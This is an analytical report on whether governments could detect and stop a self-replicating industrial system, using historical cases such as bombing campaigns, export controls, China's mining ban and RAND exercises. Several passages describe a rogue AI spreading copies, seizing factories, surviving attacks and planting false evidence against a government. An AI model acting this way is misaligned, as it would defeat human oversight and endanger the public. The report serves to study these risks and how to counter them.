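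The Chinese company Huawei is a well-documented case of stockpiling and substitution. In May 2020 the US government barred chipmakers that used American technology from supplying it, but allowed 120 days for orders already in production. Huawei used the time to stockpile chips. Its revenue still fell by 29% in 2021. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, a few years behind the best TSMC could make. The embargo hurt Huawei badly for about three years and gave it a strong reason to find another supplier. A state building a self-replicating system might also have a national chip industry to turn to, but few other builders would.

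Enforcement against middlemen is slower still. Lau and colleagues describe how Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore importer of Nvidia hardware, before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce did not put the company on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, a week after it issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A project that doubled every year could have doubled during that one case.

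Cutting off robots or their parts also hurts other customers. The US communications regulator recently banned new models of routers, drones and certain robots made abroad, then began granting temporary exemptions. Neenan (2026), in *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*, reports that the latest exemption went to router suppliers, who needed to change approved equipment because of component shortages.

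### How long the machines would keep running

Cutting off supplies stops growth long before it stops production. If an AI cluster had faults as often as Meta's did during the Llama 3 training run, and every fault destroyed a chip, the cluster would lose chips at a rate of about 17% a year, and half would still work after four years. Technicians can repair many such faults, so the real losses would be smaller.

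Mechanical parts may fail sooner. A bearing designed for 20,000 hours lasts about 2.3 years if the machine runs day and night. The builder could then strip some plants for spares to keep the others going. Russian airlines did the same with their planes after Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts in March 2022, and they also bought parts through middlemen. Reuters examined customs records in 2023 and found that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts had reached Russian carriers in a little over a year. Most of the Western-built fleet was still flying years after the cut-off.

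A project of 32 plants might therefore go on making vehicles, drones or weapons for several years after its supplies are cut off. A government that only wants to prevent further growth can accept that. If the project is dangerous at its present size, the government has to disconnect its power or take control of the site.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

The closest test of shutting down dispersed industrial computing took place in China in 2021. Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialised computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles to earn bitcoin. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China had 46% of the world's bitcoin-mining power that April. On 21 May a State Council committee called for a crackdown, and provincial governments followed.

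Inner Mongolia published its measures before the end of May, and Xinjiang and Qinghai ordered shutdowns around 9 June. On 18 June, authorities in Sichuan, where many miners used cheap hydropower, told power companies to find and disconnect 26 suspected mining projects by 20 June. The bitcoin network's computing power roughly halved between mid-May and early July. In September, national agencies banned new mining projects, told banks not to finance them and began moving mining into the "eliminated" category of the industrial catalogue.

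Much of the industry moved. The American share of world mining rose from 17% in April to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8% to 18%. By December the network had recovered its earlier computing power. Miners could pack their computers into containers and plug them in abroad. A steelworks can't be moved that way, but a secret group or an AI system might still be able to move its chips, designs and most valuable robots.

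Some mining also continued in China. Cambridge's figures show the country's share falling to zero in July and August, then jumping to 22% in September. These estimates rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. Nobody could have rebuilt so much capacity in a month, so many miners had probably been hiding their locations. By January 2022 China still had about 21%. If the global network drew roughly 10 gigawatts, China's share used about 2 gigawatts. That is 200 times the 10 megawatts at which the project is first detected in the response-window table. In late 2025 industry data still put China's share at about 14%.

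Local officials helped some miners keep operating, at least for a time. In Jiangxi province, a senior official named Xiao Yi protected a company whose computers used about a tenth of the electricity in the city of Fuzhou between 2017 and 2020. He had subordinates falsify reports and reclassify the company's power use. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

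A determined government with control of the grid closed much of its bitcoin mining industry within about six weeks, but failed to eliminate it in four years. That result was tolerable for bitcoin because mining computers do not build more mining computers. If a fifth of a self-replicating system survived and kept doubling every year, it would regain its former size in about 2.3 years, unless the survivors still needed parts they could no longer buy.

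## Could sabotage or military force stop it?

Bombing also leaves some machines intact. A raid that wrecked most of a car factory would shut it down, but a self-replicating industrial system could use its remaining machines to replace the rest. How long that takes depends on the share that survives, the doubling time, and whether the surviving machines can still make everything they need.

### How quickly the survivors regrow

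Suppose a project has *N* plants and an attack leaves a fraction *s* of them working. After *k* doublings, the survivors have grown to *sN* × 2ᵏ plants. The project is back to its old size when this equals *N*, so 2ᵏ = 1/*s*. If each doubling takes a time *T*, then

recovery time = *T* × log₂(1/*s*)

| Share destroyed | Doublings lost | Recovery if doubling takes 1 year | If it takes 6 months | If it takes 1 month |
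|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 6 months | 1 month |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 months |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 years | 5 years | 10 months |

If an attack destroyed 90% of a project with 64 of the hypothetical 1,000-tonne plants, about six would survive. If their number then doubled every year, it would take about 16 months to pass 16, the most plants that the foreign government in the earlier example could halt.

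A government that can strike repeatedly does not have to destroy everything at once. To keep a project that doubles every year from growing, the government would have to destroy half of it once a year, or 16% every three months. If the project doubled every month, the government would have to destroy seven-eighths every three months.

The formula assumes that the survivors include every kind of machine in the right proportions. If an attack destroys the only furnace, and nothing left on the site can make another, the system stops growing even if 95% of it is intact. A chokepoint that partly survives is easier to rebuild. If 1% of the steel capacity is left and everything else still works, the builder can use all its steel to rebuild the steelworks first, and should recover in fewer than 6.6 doublings.

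A builder can avoid internal chokepoints by making every plant a complete copy of the system, like the 1,000-tonne plants, so that any plant that survives can rebuild the rest. Small plants are inefficient, though, so a system with one large steelworks and one chip factory would grow faster but be easier to cripple.

The formula also counts every damaged plant as destroyed. Bombs often bring down a roof but leave the machines underneath usable, and repairs usually take less time than building a new plant.

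### What bombing did to German industry

The Second World War provides the largest set of measurements. In November 1944 the American government created the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of 300 civilians and 850 military staff, to find out what bombing had done to Germany. Its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) shows that the results varied widely by target.

Until the spring of 1944, the Allies spread most of their bombs over cities and a wide range of industries. German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, partly because many factories had been running only one shift and had capacity to spare. The German air force accepted about 15,600 aircraft in 1942 and 39,800 in 1944, even though early that year the Allies bombed every aircraft plant they knew of.

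The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that bombing Germany's ball-bearing factories in the Second World War had no measurable effect on essential war production. The factories had looked like an ideal chokepoint because those in one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's supply. After the first big raid in August 1943, the town's output fell to 35% of its earlier level. The Americans lost 60 of their 291 bombers in a second raid in October and did not return for four months. Meanwhile, German manufacturers drew on large stocks, redesigned machines to use fewer bearings and moved production elsewhere. Output had recovered by autumn 1944.

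Attacks on oil worked much better. The plants that made synthetic fuel from coal were producing about 316,000 tons a month when the main campaign began in May 1944, but only 17,000 tons in September. Even so, the largest plant, at Leuna, was partly working again ten days after the first raid. The Allies had to attack it 22 times over the following year to hold its average output to 9% of capacity. Germany assigned up to 350,000 people to repair and disperse its bombed plants. A self-replicating system would do this work with its own robots, without needing outside labor.

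From September 1944, the Allies also concentrated their attacks on railways and canals. German railways loaded about 900,000 wagons a week in August 1944 but only 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Coal piled up at the mines while undamaged factories ran out of it.

A factory can stockpile months' worth of bearings, but much less of the fuel, coal and electricity it uses every day. The Allies never systematically attacked Germany's power stations, though the survey later judged that doing so would have had serious effects. So in a self-replicating system, substations and the lines between mine, furnace and factory are probably better targets than the factory halls. A desert colony would be harder to disable because its solar panels are spread over the whole site and each field can supply the machines next to it.

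### Single reactors and a computer worm

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq and that was almost ready to start. Iraq never replaced it because it could not build such a reactor itself and France did not supply another. But Iraq expanded its secret uranium enrichment work from several hundred staff to several thousand over the next decade. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer.

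Syria did not rebuild the al-Kibar reactor after Israel bombed it in 2007. Syria still had its fuel factory, but it had lost its only reactor, which it had needed North Korea's help to build. In both countries the attackers had a single target that the builder could not copy. A self-replicating system with high closure could copy itself and would not present a single target.

The best-known case of sabotage by software is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. In 2009 and 2010 it made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from MIRI, an institute that wants governments to halt advanced AI development, says the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A self-replicating system that doubled its capacity every year would recover from an 11% loss in two months.

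A worm might do more harm to such a system than Stuxnet did to Natanz. The robots would probably be identical and run the same software, so a worm that exploited a single flaw could stop all of them at once. But most of the machines would survive, and the builder could reload the software from a clean copy. MIRI makes a similar point about AI training, where developers can return to the last version they saved before the sabotage.

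### The $20,000 attack

Physical sabotage can be cheap. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI advises the US government, interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured large data centres with former special-forces soldiers. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that they found an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Officials and operators also told them of an attack on one component of a data centre that would have shut the whole centre down for months if it had succeeded.

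The published report withholds how the $20,000 attack would work, so outsiders cannot check the figure. But it plausibly attributes such long shutdowns to waiting lists of several years for some critical components. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) points out that American data centres rely on Chinese factories for many of these components. China could therefore delay the replacements as well as carry out the attack.

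If a project doubles in size every year, stopping all of it for six months to a year would set it back as much as destroying 29% to 50% of it. But most of that delay comes from waiting for an outside manufacturer. A system that made its own transformers might replace one in weeks, so saboteurs would do better to attack something it has to import. They would also need to attack every site at about the same time, because an undamaged plant would keep growing and could make spares for the others.

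### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. These attacks are the most recent test of force against a large, partly buried, multi-stage industry that could make much of its own equipment.

*Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, covers Iran's nuclear industry stage by stage. The strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges then running at Natanz and Fordow. Nearly 4,000 others were not running, which made them less vulnerable to blast, and some may still be usable. If all of these survived and none of the running ones did, Iran would have 18% of its centrifuges left. A self-replicating system reduced to that share could regain its original size in about 2.5 doublings.

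Iran also lost its only plant for turning uranium ore into yellowcake and its only plant for converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Without the gas, surviving centrifuges have nothing new to enrich. The regrowth formula leaves out chokepoints like these two plants. However, ECFR thinks Iran could rebuild the first and would probably build a secret replacement for the second if it needed one. Israel also killed between 11 and 20 nuclear scientists, but Iran has probably trained many others.

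Iran has repaired some industries much faster than others. According to Euronews, a *New York Times* analysis of satellite images, published in February 2026, found construction at more than half of about 20 damaged sites. Iran had repaired many of its ballistic-missile sites within eight months, but had done little at the main nuclear ones.

Iran's bombed nuclear sites have mostly gone unrepaired. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no work to repair the facilities damaged in 2025 and 2026, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. But The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* says that by September Iran was quickly rebuilding Taleghan 2, a suspected weapons-research building that Israel had bombed at least twice since 2024, and adding blast protection.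 CNN's satellite images showed repairs at Pickaxe Mountain and at Parchin, the military complex that contains Taleghan 2, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. Grossi may have been referring to different sites.

Damage alone probably does not explain Iran's lack of enrichment. Iran knows that American satellites are watching Isfahan and that President Trump has repeatedly talked of striking again. It may be waiting, or working somewhere that nobody has found. An attacker trying to suppress a self-replicating system by force would similarly have to keep watching and keep its bombers ready for years.

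The attackers also cannot measure what is left. UN News' *Iran-Israel crisis* (2025) reports that after the first strikes, Grossi expected "very significant" damage and asked for immediate access. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that eight months later, satellites showed regular activity at the bombed enrichment sites that inspectors could not identify. In October 2026 the IAEA still could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment. ECFR thinks most of it is trapped under Isfahan.

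This uncertainty would matter more with a system that regrows. If attackers destroy 90% of a project that doubles every year but think they destroyed 99%, it will be back to its original size in 3.3 years instead of the 6.6 they expect. The surest way to find out how much survived is to send people in. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors took apart much of the Iraqi nuclear equipment that six weeks of bombing had missed. A host government can do the same on its own territory without bombing anything first.

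### Threatening sabotage in advance

A government could also threaten an attack early to deter anyone from starting the project. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed this for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. They argue that a country that had superintelligence alone could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could start with covert interference, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally missiles. If every country expects this, none gains much by racing ahead. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

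The threat is believable only if AI projects are vulnerable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that they are, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Many AI companies also have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

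Critics doubt that anyone could say when to attack. AI improves gradually, so a rival can always take one more small step that does not seem worth a war. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. MIRI replies that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a foreign government might not see it happening. MIRI would prefer an earlier line that is easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering many of them in data centres. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also focuses on how little rivals can see of one another's progress.

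Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most forecasts, such automated research would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also think a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger retaliation. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

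A red line for a self-replicating industrial system would have to concern closure, the share of its own components that the system can make, and nobody can measure that from outside. Governments could instead set the line in megawatts or square kilometres, which satellites can estimate, but ordinary industry routinely passes any such size.

Another objection is that sabotage only causes delay. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could rebuild its data centres, move the work to other sites or put it in hardened bunkers. MIRI's author has watched exercises in which players acting as the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. The author notes that these were only a few games.

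Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might continue. They argue that it would then have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that refusing inspections and fortifying its sites would confirm its hostile intentions. This argument is stronger for factories than for software, because a builder can copy a trained model in hours but needs months to replace a bombed steelworks. It is weaker if the system makes its own concrete and digs its own tunnels, because protection then costs the builder much less.

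The most serious objection is that threats could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects become resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles are left to deter them, and using missiles risks nuclear escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoia and to misread what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections would reduce it. They may be right that rivals would be tempted to attack anyway, but that does not show that announcing the threat would make either side safer, especially while no inspections exist.

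Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI industries, and would have the United States disperse, hide and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want an AI industry that can survive disruption. Such measures might make war less likely, but they would make a self-replicating system that grew inside a protected industry harder to stop, even for its own government if an AI took control of it.

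Whether threats work also depends on who controls the system. A state or a company has property and people to lose, but a secret group may doubt that anyone will find it, and an AI system acting without authority might accept the loss of many copies of itself as long as others survived.

### Weapons against an AI system in many countries

In the most extreme scenario, copies of such an AI run all over the world and threaten governments or humanity as a whole. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines three responses that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

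The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires. The peak field is about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire and burn out small components. To get a field that strong at ground level, the explosion generally has to be less than 100 kilometres up. At that height the pulse may reach more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. For a tenth of the Earth's land, the calculation is

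15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

There would have to be pauses between them, because each explosion ionises the air and weakens the next pulse.

Nobody knows how well this would work. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and many data centres are built in a similar way. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the computers, leaving people without electricity while the AI kept running on shielded machines. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and fire back. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

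The second response is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI could not spread or coordinate. Officials could order the largest network operators to withdraw the routes that tell data where to go, but many of these operators are outside the United States. Officials could also switch off the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers are in American territory. Most lookups would fail about a day after the shutdown, although an AI that had stored the numerical addresses could still use them. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would remain. Any of these measures would also interrupt banking, emergency services and the control of power grids.

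The third response is to release specialised AI programs that either hunt the rogue AI or multiply to use up the computing power it needs. This is speculative, and people could lose control of these programs too.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is reliable and that governments should prepare together before a crisis. He leaves out bombing and local power cuts because they would be hard to carry out worldwide, but says local measures would probably be better wherever officials can identify specific targets.

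A self-replicating industrial system provides such targets because its furnaces and mines cannot move between countries in minutes, as its software can. The solar colony that reaches 10 gigawatts covers about 1,000 square kilometres, 1% of the area that one high-altitude explosion would expose to a strong pulse. A government that knew where the colony was could cut its cables or bomb its transformers without blacking out the surrounding region. Disconnecting the internet could also stop any machines that depend on a distant data centre.

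If its factories were destroyed, the AI could start again with rented computers and a new seed. But it would lose its accumulated doublings, which are the hardest thing to replace after ten years of growth.

### Defended sites and nuclear-armed builders

Defences increase the number of weapons an attacker needs. Suppose each weapon has an even chance of getting through and destroying the plant it is aimed at. Seven weapons per plant would leave (½)⁷, or about 0.8%, of the plants working. That takes 448 weapons for 64 plants and 7,168 for 1,024. The number of weapons needed doubles whenever the number of plants doubles, and few governments could double their stock of long-range missiles every year. An attacker with 1,000 such weapons could stop a project of up to about 140 plants. That limit might be lower if the project also used its factories to make interceptors, which would reduce each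 weapon's chance of success.

Building underground also makes the system harder to stop. In June 2025 the United States used 14 bombs of more than 13 tonnes each against Iran's underground nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and no other country is known to have such a bomb or a bomber that can carry it. Most governments could not stop a factory as deep as Fordow, even when it first opened. But even a mostly buried system would probably have some important parts above ground.

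Attacking a state project in China or the United States would be riskier than the past strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons when their enemies bombed them. Mazarr argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack could be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one.

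Nuclear weapons do not fully deter attacks on a country's industry. Ukrainian drones have hit Russian oil refineries many times since 2024, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war, and global dominance did not depend on the refineries. A government that believed its self-replicating system would let it dominate the world might take much greater risks to protect it.

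For these reasons, a foreign government's stopping limit against a nuclear-armed state may depend very little on the project's size. It could be close to zero from the day construction starts, however early the government finds the site. If the builder is instead a secret group or an AI system acting without authority, the host country's nuclear weapons are much less of an obstacle, because its own government would probably want the project stopped.

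## Would governments decide to act in time?

A government that finds a self-replicating industrial system while it can still be stopped must also decide to stop it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures of detection from failures of action, in which officials know about a danger but respond late or not at all. The Covid-19 pandemic involved both. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and later concluded that "February 2020 was a lost month". Early infections in parts of Europe doubled about every three days, so they could double about ten times in a month.

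### A useful factory that breaks no law

Officials would find it hardest to act against a licensed company with customers and a payroll. Binder thinks factories might employ more people during the first years of an automation boom, because investors would want new plants faster than robots could staff them. Davidson and Hadshar, of Forethought, likewise expect a first phase in which AI directs human workers, and guess that this phase could raise physical output about tenfold. The company's project might therefore be creating jobs while it was still small enough to stop easily.

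Governments could also disagree about the system's purpose. In 2007 Israel asked the United States to bomb Syria's al-Kibar reactor. President Bush wrote in his memoirs that he declined because his intelligence agencies could not confirm a weapons programme. Israel had the same photographs as the United States and bombed the reactor itself. A plant that makes machine tools and robots has far more innocent uses than a plutonium reactor, so governments would have even more room to disagree about its purpose.

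In most countries, nobody has the job of looking at the whole project. A planning office, a utility regulator and a trade ministry could each check the project against its own rules and correctly find that the company had broken none of them. The American communications regulator approved SpaceX's million satellites in a similar way.

Each expansion would also look like the one before. An official who reviews a plan to go from 16 plants to 32 sees a request for more of something that has run safely for years. Refusing has an obvious downside, while approving does no visible harm for at least another year. Officials may therefore be tempted to keep gathering evidence until the last safe moment, but they can do that only if they know how many plants they are able to halt. If they think they can halt 64 plants but can halt only 32, and the number of plants doubles every year, they will act a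 year too late.

### The pressure to build first

Some forecasters expect governments to help such projects because they fear falling behind a rival. In 80000_Hours' *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, describes how this might happen between the United States and China. In his scenario, once AI can do research by itself, the company that owns it wants to expand into the physical world. It buys car factories or partners with their owners, then converts the factories to make robots, since cars and robots use similar parts. It pays millions of people to work in special economic zones, where AI coaches unskilled workers through their phones. Robots then take over more and more of the work.

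Kokotajlo thinks an industrial build-up in special economic zones, where a government has relaxed its usual rules, could go about five times faster than American industry's mobilisation for the Second World War. His scenario therefore assumes that the government has already approved the build-up. He expects governments eventually to see a rival's AI progress as a threat to their existence, much as a country without nuclear weapons sees a hostile neighbour's bomb programme. He also thinks they could fear superintelligence more than nuclear weapons, because strong norms discourage countries from using nuclear weapons and no such norm covers superintelligence.

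Binder reaches a similar conclusion from his growth figures. At one doubling a year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. The temptation would return every year, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes." *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the countries most willing to cut corners on safety would have an advantage in such a race, and that more careful countries may lower their own standards to keep up.

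These arguments apply mainly to states and to companies operating with permission. A government in a race has strong reasons to shut down a factory run by a secret group, or by an AI acting without authority. But it might prefer to take the factory over and keep it running. If it misjudged who controlled the machines, it could end up protecting an unauthorised AI.

Binder's claim that somebody would always say yes also ignores closure. A small country that welcomed the robots would still need chips, bearings and machine tools from countries that had refused them. Its consent would matter much less if those suppliers all refused to sell, though a large industrial state such as China would depend far less on imports.

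### Would authoritarian states move faster?

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in industrial growth. Such a state could build the most factories even if a rival built the most capable AI. One plausible reason is that it can override local objections and invest more of its national income in new factories.

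Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) notes that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index that year, ahead of France, Germany and Japan. Chinese firms are competitive or dominant in electric vehicles, clean energy and commercial drones, all of which use parts that robots need. In *The Robot Revolution Will Trigger New Fault Lines for Democracies*, Hiebert expects people to react far more viscerally to robots than to AI software, and thinks open societies will find that anxiety hardest to manage.

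But one successful country is weak evidence for a general rule. Project Syndicate's *The Myth of Authoritarian Growth* points out that for every authoritarian country that has grown rapidly, several have floundered. A government that can force a project through can also close one quickly, as China did with much of its bitcoin mining. It may also have a strong motive to close one, since rulers who tolerate no rivals would be alarmed by an industrial system they did not control. The greater danger is probably that the rulers want the system for themselves, because courts, newspapers and opposition parties would have little power to object.

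### What already holds industry back

The case against the race argument starts from the fact that voters and governments already restrict useful industries. American voters backed nearly all the local limits on data centres put to them in November 2026, despite the money and jobs on offer. Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis. The officials who approve a plant do not receive its profits, but the public will blame them if something goes wrong, so they often have more reason to refuse than economists assume.

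Adoption has been slow as well. Davidson and Hadshar report that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy grants that AI able to do everything people do would be transformative, but points out that several transformative technologies since the Industrial Revolution have not led to explosive growth.

Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but doubts that regulation can stop it. A delay could still be very valuable. If ordinary permits and local disputes stretched the doubling time from one year to two, a project would take 20 years instead of ten to grow from 10 megawatts to 10 gigawatts. This could happen without any government recognising the danger. However, the rules would mainly delay builders who apply for permits, and a government that thought it was in a race could waive them, as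 in Kokotajlo's special economic zones. German politicians faced no such race when they gave up nuclear power, because they did not expect a neighbour to use it to dominate them.

### Brazil's satellite alerts

Brazil shows how much enforcement can vary even when detection is fast. In 2004 INPE, the country's space research institute, launched an alert system called DETER. Its analysts compare new satellite images of the Amazon with older ones and send the location of each fresh clearing to IBAMA, the federal environmental agency. At first they sent alerts about every two weeks and could detect only clearings larger than 25 hectares. The alerts have been daily since 2011 and have covered clearings as small as about 3 hectares since 2015. Clouds can still hide a clearing for weeks, but that is much shorter than the median lag of three and a half years in detecting secret state projects.

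| Year to July | Amazon forest cleared | What the government was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,800 km² | Starting the alerts |
| 2012 | 4,600 km² | Sending inspectors to alerts and restricting farm credit |
| 2021 | 13,000 km² | Acting on few alerts |
| 2025 | 5,800 km² | Fining and raiding again |

Falling prices for beef and soya probably explain part of the drop after 2004, but the economists Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha used cloud cover to isolate the effect of enforcement. Clouds block the satellites more in some places and years than in others, for reasons unrelated to policy. Where clouds hid more of the forest, IBAMA issued fewer fines, and people then cleared more land. So the alerts reduced deforestation when inspectors acted on them.

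President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in January 2019, favoured opening the Amazon to farming and mining. When the alerts showed a surge in clearing that summer, he called the data false and his government dismissed INPE's director. MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping network, found that from 2019 to early 2022 the authorities acted on only about 2% of deforestation alerts. Those cases covered roughly 13% of the cleared area, which suggests inspectors concentrated on the largest clearings. After President Lula's government took over in January 2023, IBAMA roughly doubled its fines for forest offences in the Amazon. By 2025, annual clearing was less than half of its 2021 peak.

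Illegal gold mining in the territory of the Yanomami, an indigenous people, is a closer parallel because it grew by doubling. According to the Hutukara Yanomami Association, the mined area doubled twice in a little over four years, from about 1,200 hectares in October 2018 to about 5,000 in December 2022. The growth was visible in satellite images. In 2021 a Supreme Court justice ordered the government to protect the territory, but thousands of miners stayed. In early 2023 the new government sent in police and soldiers, destroyed the miners' aircraft and cut off their fuel. Most of the miners left within months, although some came back and the mined area still grew slightly that year.

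The mines were clearly illegal, their purpose was known, and the government had the means to remove them, but it still let them grow fourfold. A project that doubled every year would have grown about 18-fold in the same time. The raids worked quickly partly because the miners depended on flights and fuel from outside, and a system with high closure would have fewer supplies to cut.

### RAND's exercise on a rogue AI

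Brazilian officials knew whom they were dealing with, but *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated crisis in which American officials did not. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president, while a facilitator played the national security adviser.

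The four groups had 50 participants in total. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, compared with only one of the 12 people in the third.

In the first round, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were seizing factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

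The participants' advice in the first round depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Necessary partner |

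The United States could not mobilise against China around Taiwan and also seek its close cooperation, so participants wanted to know who was responsible before they committed to either. They found some steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Fear of further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures.

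Participants also disagreed about what ordinary people should do. In the two groups that discussed this, some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. In all four sessions, participants doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines on a large scale. Private companies own most of them, and many come from abroad. Proposals for counterattacks in the second round ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

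Smith and colleagues report recurring themes but do not count how many people favoured each response. They also changed the scenario slightly between runs, so the results are better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what they would decide. Officials might find it even harder to agree on a response to a self-replicating industrial system. The exercise opened with 26 deaths, which made doing nothing impossible, and it revealed the culprit after a week. A growing factory might harm nobody for years, and its builder could remain unknown all that time.

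A government that is wrong about who built a self-replicating system could make the system much harder to stop. For example, American analysts might find one in China and assume that it belongs to the state, when an AI is running it without authority. Threats or sabotage would then antagonise the only government that could search the site and cut off its power. An AI that understood this would have a reason to plant evidence against one government or the other.

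### When the government needs the project

Stopping a project costs a government more as the project grows, because the government may come to depend on the taxes it pays. Suppose a licensed system pays taxes equal to 0.5% of the government's revenue when officials first recognise it. If the system and its tax payments double every year, the payments will equal 16% of that original revenue after five years. Stopping the system would then force the government to raise taxes or cut spending sharply, though it could have given up the money in the first year.

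A government could depend on the system even more for weapons than for money. A country that got its drones and ammunition from the system would weaken its defence by closing it, and its generals would object most when relations with a rival were worst. An autocrat might value the system even more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that even dictators now rely on supporters who can desert them, whereas an army of loyal robots could not. Binder extends the point to citizens, whom governments have always needed as taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines supply the money and the army, rulers could ignore their people, as some governments that live on oil revenue already do. Citizens are the most likely to demand a shutdown, but they would then have lost much of their power to get one.

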